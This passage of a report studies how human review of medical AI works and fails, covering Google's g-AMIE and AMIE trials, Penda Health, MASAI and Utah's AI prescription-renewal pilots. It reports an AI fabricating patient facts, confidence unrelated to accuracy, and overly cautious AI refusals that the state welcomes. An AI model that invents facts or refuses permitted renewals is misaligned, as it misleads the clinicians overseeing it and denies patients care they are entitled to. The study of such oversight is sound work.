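This needn't take much extra time. A triage nurse could read the patient's message and choose a disposition before seeing the AI's. She would then spend more time only on the cases where the two differ.

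Kim and colleagues tested a similar design with 50 pharmacists, in which the AI showed its advice only when that advice differed from the pharmacist's decision. When the AI challenged a correct decision, the pharmacists' trust in it fell more than when they had seen its advice from the start. The study measured trust and not accuracy, but it suggests that frequent false challenges would lead reviewers to dismiss valid ones.

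### Showing uncertainty and reasons

Showing reviewers how confident the AI is can help only if it is less confident when it is wrong. The chatbots that gave high-confidence answers to nearly every psychiatric case would have reassured reviewers even when those answers were wrong.

The certainty chart also creates extra work. Pharmacists who saw it accepted 94.1% of correctly filled bottles when the AI recommended accepting them, compared with 99.2% for those who saw only the match display. The average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. At that volume, the five-point difference would mean around 60 more needless double checks a week. Those checks may be worth doing if the chart stops more wrong drugs, but the trial is too small to settle that.

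Showing reviewers the AI's explanations is a less promising remedy. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A service can instead withhold some of the AI's recommendations so that reviewers have to think for themselves, but they then lose the help of an AI that is often right.

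### Caseload, source data and the freedom to refuse

A caseload limit gives reviewers enough time to read. A service can set one by timing careful reviews. If a typical case takes a good nurse four minutes, 15 an hour is the most she could do without a break, and 10 to 12 is more realistic.

Halving each reviewer's caseload doubles the staff needed, so the cost is easy to calculate. With the values used earlier to estimate a checkpoint's net benefit, each extra minute per case is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least five percentage points. A service can test whether it does by giving two groups of reviewers different caseloads and the same planted errors.

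Access to source data means the reviewer can see the patient's own words, test results and medication list alongside the AI's version. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. An extreme example is a physician in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* who assumed the tool's notes were accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak.

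Reading the source can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock cites a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient conversations, which found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save. A company that promises both careful review and large time savings should have to show that it delivers both.

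Finally, reviewers need to be free to reject the AI's output. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a 2026 commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the ability to intervene in practice. A pharmacist may have the authority to reject an AI's prescription renewal but no quick way to reach a doctor who could write a better one. If rejecting it would leave the patient without blood pressure tablets over the weekend, she will probably approve it.

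Employers can discourage reviewers from pausing or refusing without forbidding either. A scorecard that counts only completed cases penalizes the nurse who stops to phone a patient. Requiring a written reason for refusals but not for approvals makes refusing more work than approving. Asking for a few words in both cases would be better, as would requiring no reason for either and auditing a sample of each.

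Refusals need auditing because reviewers can distrust an AI too much. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians lost confidence in the tool because a minority of its recommendations were poor, and they ignored many of the good ones. Blind second reviews of refused cases would show whether reviewers are stopping errors or blocking sound advice.

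## Choosing the point at which a person acts

Even an attentive reviewer can do little if a case reaches her too late or without a crucial fact. A service has to decide where, between symptom and action, a reviewer can still change the outcome. There are five main options.

### Five places to put a person

The earliest option is to limit in advance what the AI may handle. Experts decide once, for example, that the software must not advise pregnant patients. The rule then applies to every user at any hour, and no one has to wait for a reviewer or rely on a tired one. webPOISONCONTROL relies heavily on limits like these.

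Limiting which cases the software handles works only if it can recognize the excluded ones. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, at a Boston clinic. The trial excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two of the 114 patients who began it got past the screening and raised one of these subjects during the chat. Their records listed a reason for the visit that wasn't what they really wanted to discuss.

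A person can instead take part in the conversation, where she can still ask the question the software missed. Brodeur and colleagues note that at the telehealth company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. This demands a lot of staff, because a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is typing.

Pre-release review also lets a person act before harm occurs, but the reviewer can work through the cases at their own pace. Escalation sends only a minority of cases to a person, who can then have a proper conversation with each of those patients.

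The last option is a check at the point of action, such as a pharmacist's check before dispensing. It can catch bad advice from any source, including a chatbot with no clinician oversight, and the patient is often there to answer questions. But it exists only where the patient needs someone else's help to act, so it misses patients who follow advice to stay home or to take a tablet they already have.

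Retrospective review complements all five by revealing what they miss, though too late for the first patients affected.

### Google's test of withheld advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested pre-release review with g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history but withholds individual advice. If a patient asks whether a symptom could be cancer, g-AMIE replies that it can't give a diagnosis at this stage. A second program screens every reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion.

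Nobody has to be on duty while the patient chats with the software. After the chat, the software writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorizes the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers used 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each one three times by text:

- once with g-AMIE
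- once with a primary care physician, from a group of 20 with roughly five years' experience or less
- once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, from a group of 20

The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty more experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
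|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favorable rating for the whole process, including review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE also covered 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. It was clearly the better interviewer under these rules.

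The review itself did much less well. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement. The reviewers also had no special training, and they may have edited for purposes, such as billing, that the raters weren't considering. They did consistently correct the software's fabricated facts, which they could check against the transcript.

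Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. Typing is slower than talking, so the saving compared with an ordinary visit or phone call could be smaller, or there might be none.

The use of patient actors makes the results harder to apply to real patients. Actors work from a script with a known answer, and they don't go to bed before the doctor's message arrives, as a real patient might. The job was also unfamiliar to the clinicians, who normally give advice while talking with a patient and here couldn't see or hear the patient. Some reviewers complained that they had no easy way to contact the patient, which removes much of what a human reviewer could add.

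A strict ban on individual advice could also stop the software from telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Any service that copies this design needs a tested exception for emergencies.

### From actors to real patients

In the Boston trial, 100 real patients chatted with a related version of AMIE before their urgent care appointments. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, so the trial didn't test g-AMIE's central rule. Instead, a physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm. The patients saw a clinician up to five days later.

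No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few chats, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also already screened out emergencies. Supervisors did speak to the patient three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

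The handover to the next clinician was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the medical record, so better software would probably help. But a company that counts this reading as its human check needs to record whether clinicians do it.

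Live supervision was a sensible precaution for a first trial. As a permanent arrangement, it would save doctors little time, because a doctor who watches a whole chat could often have conducted it herself.

### How escalation rules work and fail

Most services that want to save doctors' time rely on escalation, but every way of triggering it has gaps.

Clinicians can read a fixed rule, argue about it and test it on old cases. But it fails when the patient's words don't match it, as when a man having a heart attack complains of heartburn and a heavy arm. Designers can reduce this risk by making a missing answer a trigger too. If the software needs to know whether a patient is pregnant and she doesn't reply, the case should go to a person.

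Escalating cases when the software is uncertain can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it misses errors the software makes with high confidence, as the psychiatric triage test showed. In the Boston trial, AMIE's confidence rose as each chat went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

Software that reads medical images has the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a program that looks for abnormalities in pictures from inside the body. In one test on images of the gut, the program was right 85% of the time on the quarter of images where it was most certain, compared with 68% on all of them. Its accuracy was higher on that quarter mainly because it was very good at recognizing normal images there. It still missed 39% of the abnormal ones, which is a reason to have a person check even the images where the program is most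 certain.

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare a doctor who depends on escalation to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student appears at the office. They also warn that handoffs are among the riskiest moments in healthcare. A rule that correctly identifies an emergency still fails if the alert sits in a queue, so each escalation needs a time limit and a backup for when nobody answers.

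Patients' requests for a nurse are worth honoring, but they are a poor way to catch wrong advice, because people who have been falsely reassured have little reason to ask.

### Teaching software when to defer

Researchers have tried to make AI better at recognizing cases it should leave to someone else. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions. They removed essential details from some questions and added an option to decline to answer. Even highly accurate models often answered when they should have declined. Adding the option to decline made models more uncertain and more likely to abstain, while removing details had much less effect. Using larger models or more elaborate instructions helped little.

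This suggests that giving the model an explicit way to hand a case over to a person would be an easy improvement. It also suggests that a model may not detect when the fact that would decide the case is missing, which is when a patient most needs a person to step in.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three recent models a choice between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 artificial cases with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence, making 200 situations. The models disagreed in 137 of them. Even with all the evidence, one model, Qwen, asked for more in half the cases, while the others rarely did. A company that switches models may therefore change how many patients its nurses see, even if it keeps the same instructions.

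The extra choices also prevented some correct diagnoses. The version of Qwen with three choices avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones, compared with a version that could only diagnose or decline. It gained some correct diagnoses elsewhere, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Yang and Wu had no agreed standard for when a case should go to a clinician, so the study can't show which model chose best.

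Another method, called *learning to defer*, trains a separate program to send each case to either the AI or a person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Choosing between them for each decision also gave 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

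Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router had a third option of sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's opinion. It passed 38% of decisions to radiologists. The router did equally well when its only input was the condition the radiologist was looking for, without the image or the AI's output. If that holds elsewhere, a simple rule for each type of complaint might provide much of the benefit. But the dataset was small, and the researchers combined the radiologists' answers and treated them as one expert's. The study also used X-rays, whereas people seeking health advice may forget to mention relevant facts, such as having diabetes.

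### What happens after the AI defers

Researchers who study deferral often assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read real cases of patients struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination.

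The AI predicted how likely each condition was. For half the clinicians, the researchers hid its wrong predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was correct but the researchers hid it to make the system more realistic.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
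|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, unneeded treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians missed needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. This happened even though they had all confirmed that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition. They may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions that did appear in the AI's output.

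*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, concludes from this experiment that deferral moves errors instead of removing them. This slightly overstates the result, since deferral did prevent some needless treatment. But a real system would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide.

Clinicians who had used such tools before missed only slightly more with AI than without it, so practice may help. But that group also had more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference. In the meantime, an escalated case should reach the nurse as if nobody had assessed the patient, with the AI's other conclusions hidden until she has recorded her own.

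### Penda Health: the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reverses the usual roles. A clinician sees the patient and makes every decision, while an AI tool called AI Consult checks her work. The tool reads the record each time she finishes an important part, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription. A green mark means it has found no concern, a yellow mark means it has advice she can open, and a red mark means it has a warning she must acknowledge before going on.

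*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains why the timing of the check and the threshold for showing red both mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. Early versions also showed red so often for gaps in the history that Penda made that rule more lenient, while keeping red for missing vital signs.

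In a study of 39,849 visits, physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The results imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so there were many errors to catch. The researchers included employees of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

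A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured whether treatment failed within 14 days for 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reports. The tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes but didn't significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

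Some patients may have benefited greatly. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician says the tool helped her detect a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. One such story can't outweigh the trial's result, but an average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses can easily hide large benefits to a few patients.

Penda's arrangement should carry over well to telephone triage. While the mother is still on the line, software could remind the nurse that nobody has asked about a fall. In Penda's first study, history-taking errors decreased more than any other type. The arrangement carries over poorly to someone using a chatbot alone, because there is no clinician whose work the software can check.

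### MASAI: the AI decides who gets two readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. The software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score.

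Radiologists did 44% less reading with this system than with standard double reading, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was the more important test, because these include the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

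This trial is stronger evidence than anything available for chatbots. Because a radiologist still read every scan, it supports letting AI decide which patients get a second reader, but offers much weaker support for letting AI decide which patients' scans can go without a radiologist.

Reading mammograms also differs from giving health advice in ways that make the arrangement safer. The radiologist has the same image as the software, a few days' wait seldom matters, and doctors eventually diagnose most of the cancers that screening misses. With health advice, a patient's message may leave out a fact that would change the advice, and the service may never learn that it was wrong.

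Prescription renewals are a closer match. A pharmacist already checks each one before dispensing, so AI could choose which renewals a doctor should also review.

### A procedure for placing the check

The evidence favors different positions for different requests, so a service should ask the same five questions about each kind of advice it gives:

1. *Severity:* What is the worst plausible result of wrong advice? If it is mild, skip the check on every case and review a sample afterward.
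2. *Time available:* Could the harm arrive before a reviewer does, including at 3 a.m. on a holiday? If so, the software should give the cautious advice immediately, and a person should follow up.
3. *Reversibility:* If someone finds the mistake tomorrow, can she still put it right? If so, a later check may be enough. If not, a person or a fixed limit has to come before the patient acts.
4. *What the reviewer knows that the AI does not:* Name the fact or skill, and put her where she can use it. If she would see only what the AI saw and is no better at judging it, move her or give her a way to contact the patient.
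5. *Volume:* Multiply the number of cases by the minutes a careful review takes. If there aren't enough reviewers, narrow what the AI may handle or escalate fewer cases. Don't make each review shorter.

When two positions look equally good, the net benefit formula can help choose between them. The table applies the questions to four requests, using general medical knowledge and the evidence above.

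| | Chest pain at night | Toddler who swallowed tablets | Thyroid medicine renewal | Mild acne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death | Death, with some drugs | Moderate, higher in pregnancy | Mild, with creams and gels |
| Time available | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Weeks | Weeks |
| Reversibility | Often poor | Good, if treatment starts early | Mostly good | Good |
| What a person can add | Hearing the patient, asking more | Toxicology, pinning down the dose | A missing blood test, a pregnancy | Little beyond the photo |
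| Volume | Moderate | Moderate, and poison centers exist | Very high | High |
| Best position | Limit in advance, then a nurse's call | Immediate escalation | Escalation by rule, plus dispensing | Limit in advance, plus dispensing |

#### Chest pain at night

If a 58-year-old man types at 2 a.m. that his chest feels tight, a fixed rule should make the software tell him at once to call an ambulance and offer to connect the call. The software shouldn't be free to treat the symptom as indigestion. A nurse can phone him while the ambulance is on its way.

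A clinician who speaks to a middle-aged man with a tight chest may learn that he pulled a muscle yesterday and cancel his trip to the hospital. The AI can raise the urgency alone, but only a person who has spoken to him should lower it. The service should also audit decisions to lower the urgency, because clinicians on England's NHS 111 line sometimes did so for very sick patients. Requiring a person to lower the urgency will send some people with heartburn to the hospital, which is a reasonable tradeoff for patients like him.

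#### A toddler who swallowed tablets

Suppose a grandmother finds a two-year-old with an open box of blood pressure tablets and asks an AI health app what to do. One or two tablets of some of these drugs can kill a small child, even if the child still looks well. If the child is hard to wake, has a seizure or can't breathe properly, the app should tell her to call an ambulance. Otherwise it should connect her to a poison center immediately and pass on what she has typed.

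The specialist can ask her to count the tablets left in the box and work out the largest possible dose. A tool with tested limits for each drug, such as webPOISONCONTROL, could safely allow some children to stay home without a call. A general chatbot shouldn't make that decision, because poison centers already have the staff and the phone line, and there is little to gain from letting it guess.

#### A thyroid medicine renewal

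A woman has taken the same dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement, for six years. The wrong dose can strain her heart or weaken her bones, though this usually takes months, and running out would also harm her. A doctor who approves the renewal from a list showing only the drug and dose would add almost no protection.

The software could renew the prescription if the dose hasn't changed, a blood test from the past year is normal, and she reports no pregnancy or new heart symptoms. If any of these conditions isn't met, a clinician should review the case, and she should get a short supply to cover the wait. The pharmacist should see the date and result of the blood test when dispensing. A new service could start with a doctor approving every renewal and then reduce that review in stages, as Utah's pilots do.

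#### Mild acne

A 19-year-old sends an AI photos of a few spots on her forehead. If the AI may choose only from a short list of creams and gels, the worst likely result is sore skin or a few wasted weeks. A doctor looking at the same photos would seldom add enough to justify the doctor's time. Fixed limits should exclude patients who are pregnant or have scarring. They should also exclude all tablets, because one oral acne drug, isotretinoin, can cause severe birth defects. A pharmacist can ask about pregnancy again at the counter, and a dermatologist can review a sample of cases each month.

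The answer changes if the patient adds that her skin makes her want to die. Her acne is still mild, but she now needs a person immediately, and the software has to detect that sentence in a request for a cream.

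## Loosening a checkpoint in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is looking for a middle course between having doctors check every AI prescription and having them check none. A company starts with physicians reviewing every prescription, then reduces review as evidence builds that the AI is safe. This works only if the early reviews can reveal the errors that will matter once doctors review less. Results from the first pilot, run by the New York startup Doctronic, suggest that these reviews reveal some kinds of error and miss others.

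Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and patients have used the service since about the start of 2026.

### From empty bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a man is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and can't get an appointment for a month. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, the AI can renew his prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The renewal takes five steps:

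1. An outside identity service confirms who he is.
2. He uploads a photo of the bottle or label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to his identity.
3. The software looks him up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests.
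5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The AI must also hand off cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing problems. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. If the renewal goes through, the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. That notice may prompt the pharmacist to check more carefully, but the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to share the patient's answers or latest blood test, which would give her information to review.

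The agreement listed 192 medicines, from vitamins and cough remedies to antidepressants and blood thinners, and no controlled drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, which leaves 190.

### How many cases the doctors review

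The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's contract originally let it move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The office has since changed the contract so that each medication group moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Accounts that apply the 250 to the whole pilot are describing the original contract, while those that apply it to each class of drug are describing the revised one.

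This is a big improvement. Under the old rule, Doctronic could in principle have finished phase one with 250 renewals of vitamins, antacids and allergy tablets, then released blood thinner renewals without a physician checking them first. The agreement's drug list has nine classes. If the state uses those as its groups, physicians must review about 2,250 renewals before release. Even so, they would review few renewals of each drug in a large class. The list has about 40 cardiovascular drugs, so physicians would see each one about six times on average.

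Sources also disagree about how many renewals physicians will review in phase two. HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report that physicians will check only a 10% sample. The signed agreement requires them to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, and the state's list of later changes doesn't include any reduction in that review. The 10% figure probably comes from phase three.

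### What either-of-two agreement means

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the approvals, or 97% when the approval of either of two physicians was enough. They judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. Out of 100 requests that reached a decision, that works out roughly as follows:

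| The AI's decision and the physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI approved, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI approved, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI approved, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought that was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought it was overly cautious | 9 |

According to TechTarget, when the first physician didn't accept an approval, they wanted more information, such as lab results. A second physician then reviewed these cases and accepted about two-thirds of the approvals, which raised the share accepted from 91% to 97%.

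The second look could only raise the figure, because nobody asked a second physician about the approvals that the first had accepted. If Doctronic had required both physicians to agree, the figure could not have been higher than 91%. When either physician's approval is enough, even careless reviewing can look good. If two physicians each approved 80% of renewals at random, without reading them, 96% would get at least one approval.

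There is a fair argument for asking a second physician, since good doctors differ and one doctor's request for more information doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, goes further and reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison would be useful if two physicians had independently read the same ordinary cases, but the second physician saw only the disputed ones, so the published percentages can't establish it.

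The refusals are less worrying. The state said, in a comment reposted by Human Progress, that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that an unnecessary video appointment is a small inconvenience in exchange for safety. But Adam Oskowitz, a physician who cofounded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A looser version might also approve more renewals that it should have refused, and the earlier reviews wouldn't show this because they tested the stricter version. The agreement allows regular updates but doesn't restart the count of reviewed cases after an update. The count should restart, at least when an update makes approval easier.

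### The October 2026 figures

The newest data come from Doctronic's own reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. KUER, a public radio station in Salt Lake City, published them on October 22, 2026. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), from the newsletter Nonalgorithmic, summarizes them. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

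That is about a quarter, far below the 72% that the AI approved in the first five months. The two figures probably count different things. The lower one may include patients who never reached a decision because they gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. If the AI was still approving about 72% of the cases it decided, well over half of all requests ended before a decision. The people running the service ought to find out why, since it is meant to help patients who struggle to get renewals.

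With fewer than 600 renewals, the pilot can have filled at most two groups of 250, so if the state is applying its new rule, most of the drugs must still be in phase one.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals are the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2%, similar to the 3% that neither physician accepted in the earlier data. In phase two, the pharmacy would have received these renewals before any physician saw them.

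Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. The state is now reviewing the company's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. This outside review matters because the physicians who produced the agreement figures work for Doctronic.

### How much zero harm can prove

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence that harm is rare, because the number of cases was small.

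If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When none has been seen, the highest plausible rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 250 renewals, it is about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of renewals gives a quick approximation.

| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
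|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. But for drugs that patients take for years, even 0.3% per renewal would be unacceptable. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. At fewer than 600 renewals every nine months, the pilot would need more than 37 years.

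The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every harm. Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse outcome it learns of, but the agreement doesn't require it to contact each patient afterward. A man who collapses from low blood pressure may never connect the fall with a prescription renewal, and his hospital may not know that an AI approved the renewal. webPOISONCONTROL's follow-up data has the same weakness.

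Zero complaints in phase one would also be a result for the AI and a physician working together, so it couldn't show what would have happened without the physician. It would be more useful to count the AI approvals that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it analyzed as none, minor or minor to moderate. If outside clinicians confirmed those ratings, they would be better evidence for loosening the check than an absence of complaints.

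The monthly sample in phase three will find rare errors only slowly. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and three contain a serious error. A 5% sample would include one of those errors about once every seven months, and a reviewer would still have to recognize it.

### Stricter gates for Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements set clearer pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled drugs. It refers the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

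Nolla Health's AI can go further and issue a first prescription, but only for low-risk acne treatments applied to the skin. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The table compares the stages, based on the agreements and the state's summaries.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription in stage one, by two physicians |
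| Test for moving on | State approval, with no set agreement rate in the contract | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

A *hard stop* is a rule that makes the software stop and hand the case to a person. The state describes Nolla's first test as covering "hundreds of cases". If that meant 300 cases with no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%. That is tolerable only because the worst likely result of a wrong acne cream is mild.

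The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a 98% agreement mark for Legion. To clear it, a company can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. Doctronic would have had about 22 at its early rate of 91%, and even the more generous figure of 97% would fall short. The state has therefore let Doctronic proceed without an agreement rate that it requires of Legion. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's AI is worse, because the services handle different drugs and may count agreement differently.

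An AI could also pass the first test by chance. If physicians would disagree with 3% of its decisions in the long run, it still has about a one in eight chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250 cases. The second test, on 1,000 cases, makes a lucky pass much less likely, but by then prescriptions go out before anyone reviews them.

A higher pass mark also doesn't correct for inattentive reviewers, and a company that employs its own reviewers has a reason to prefer agreeable ones. The state could fix both problems by planting errors in phase one and requiring reviewers to catch, say, 80% of them before it counts any of their agreement as evidence.

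Nolla's two-physician rule is the reverse of the one behind Doctronic's 97%. Both physicians must approve a Nolla prescription, so a single objection stops it. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and Nolla's service then returns to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but has no automatic return to phase one. Every staged pilot should have an automatic step back, because officials may hesitate to shut down a service over a single bad case.

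### The blood test nobody sees

The man who takes lisinopril feels well, but a hospital blood test shows that his kidneys have weakened over the past year. Surescripts shows only that he has collected the same dose every three months. When the chatbot asks whether he has had his blood tests, he truthfully says yes. Nothing in the record suggests a problem, so the AI approves a dose that may now be too high.

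A physician who reviews only the information the AI gathered may also approve an inappropriate renewal. The 97% agreement figure can't rule out such mistakes, because the reviewers used the AI's information to judge whether renewal was appropriate. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues point out that public materials don't show that Doctronic's system can access lab results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as concluding that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

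The state considered requiring access to the full medical record, but chose a softer rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic must recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment. Patients can refuse both and still get the renewal, and Doctronic records why they refused.

The memo has three main arguments for this. First, a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Second, doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's records. Third, the drug list excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, and physicians review every renewal in phase one.

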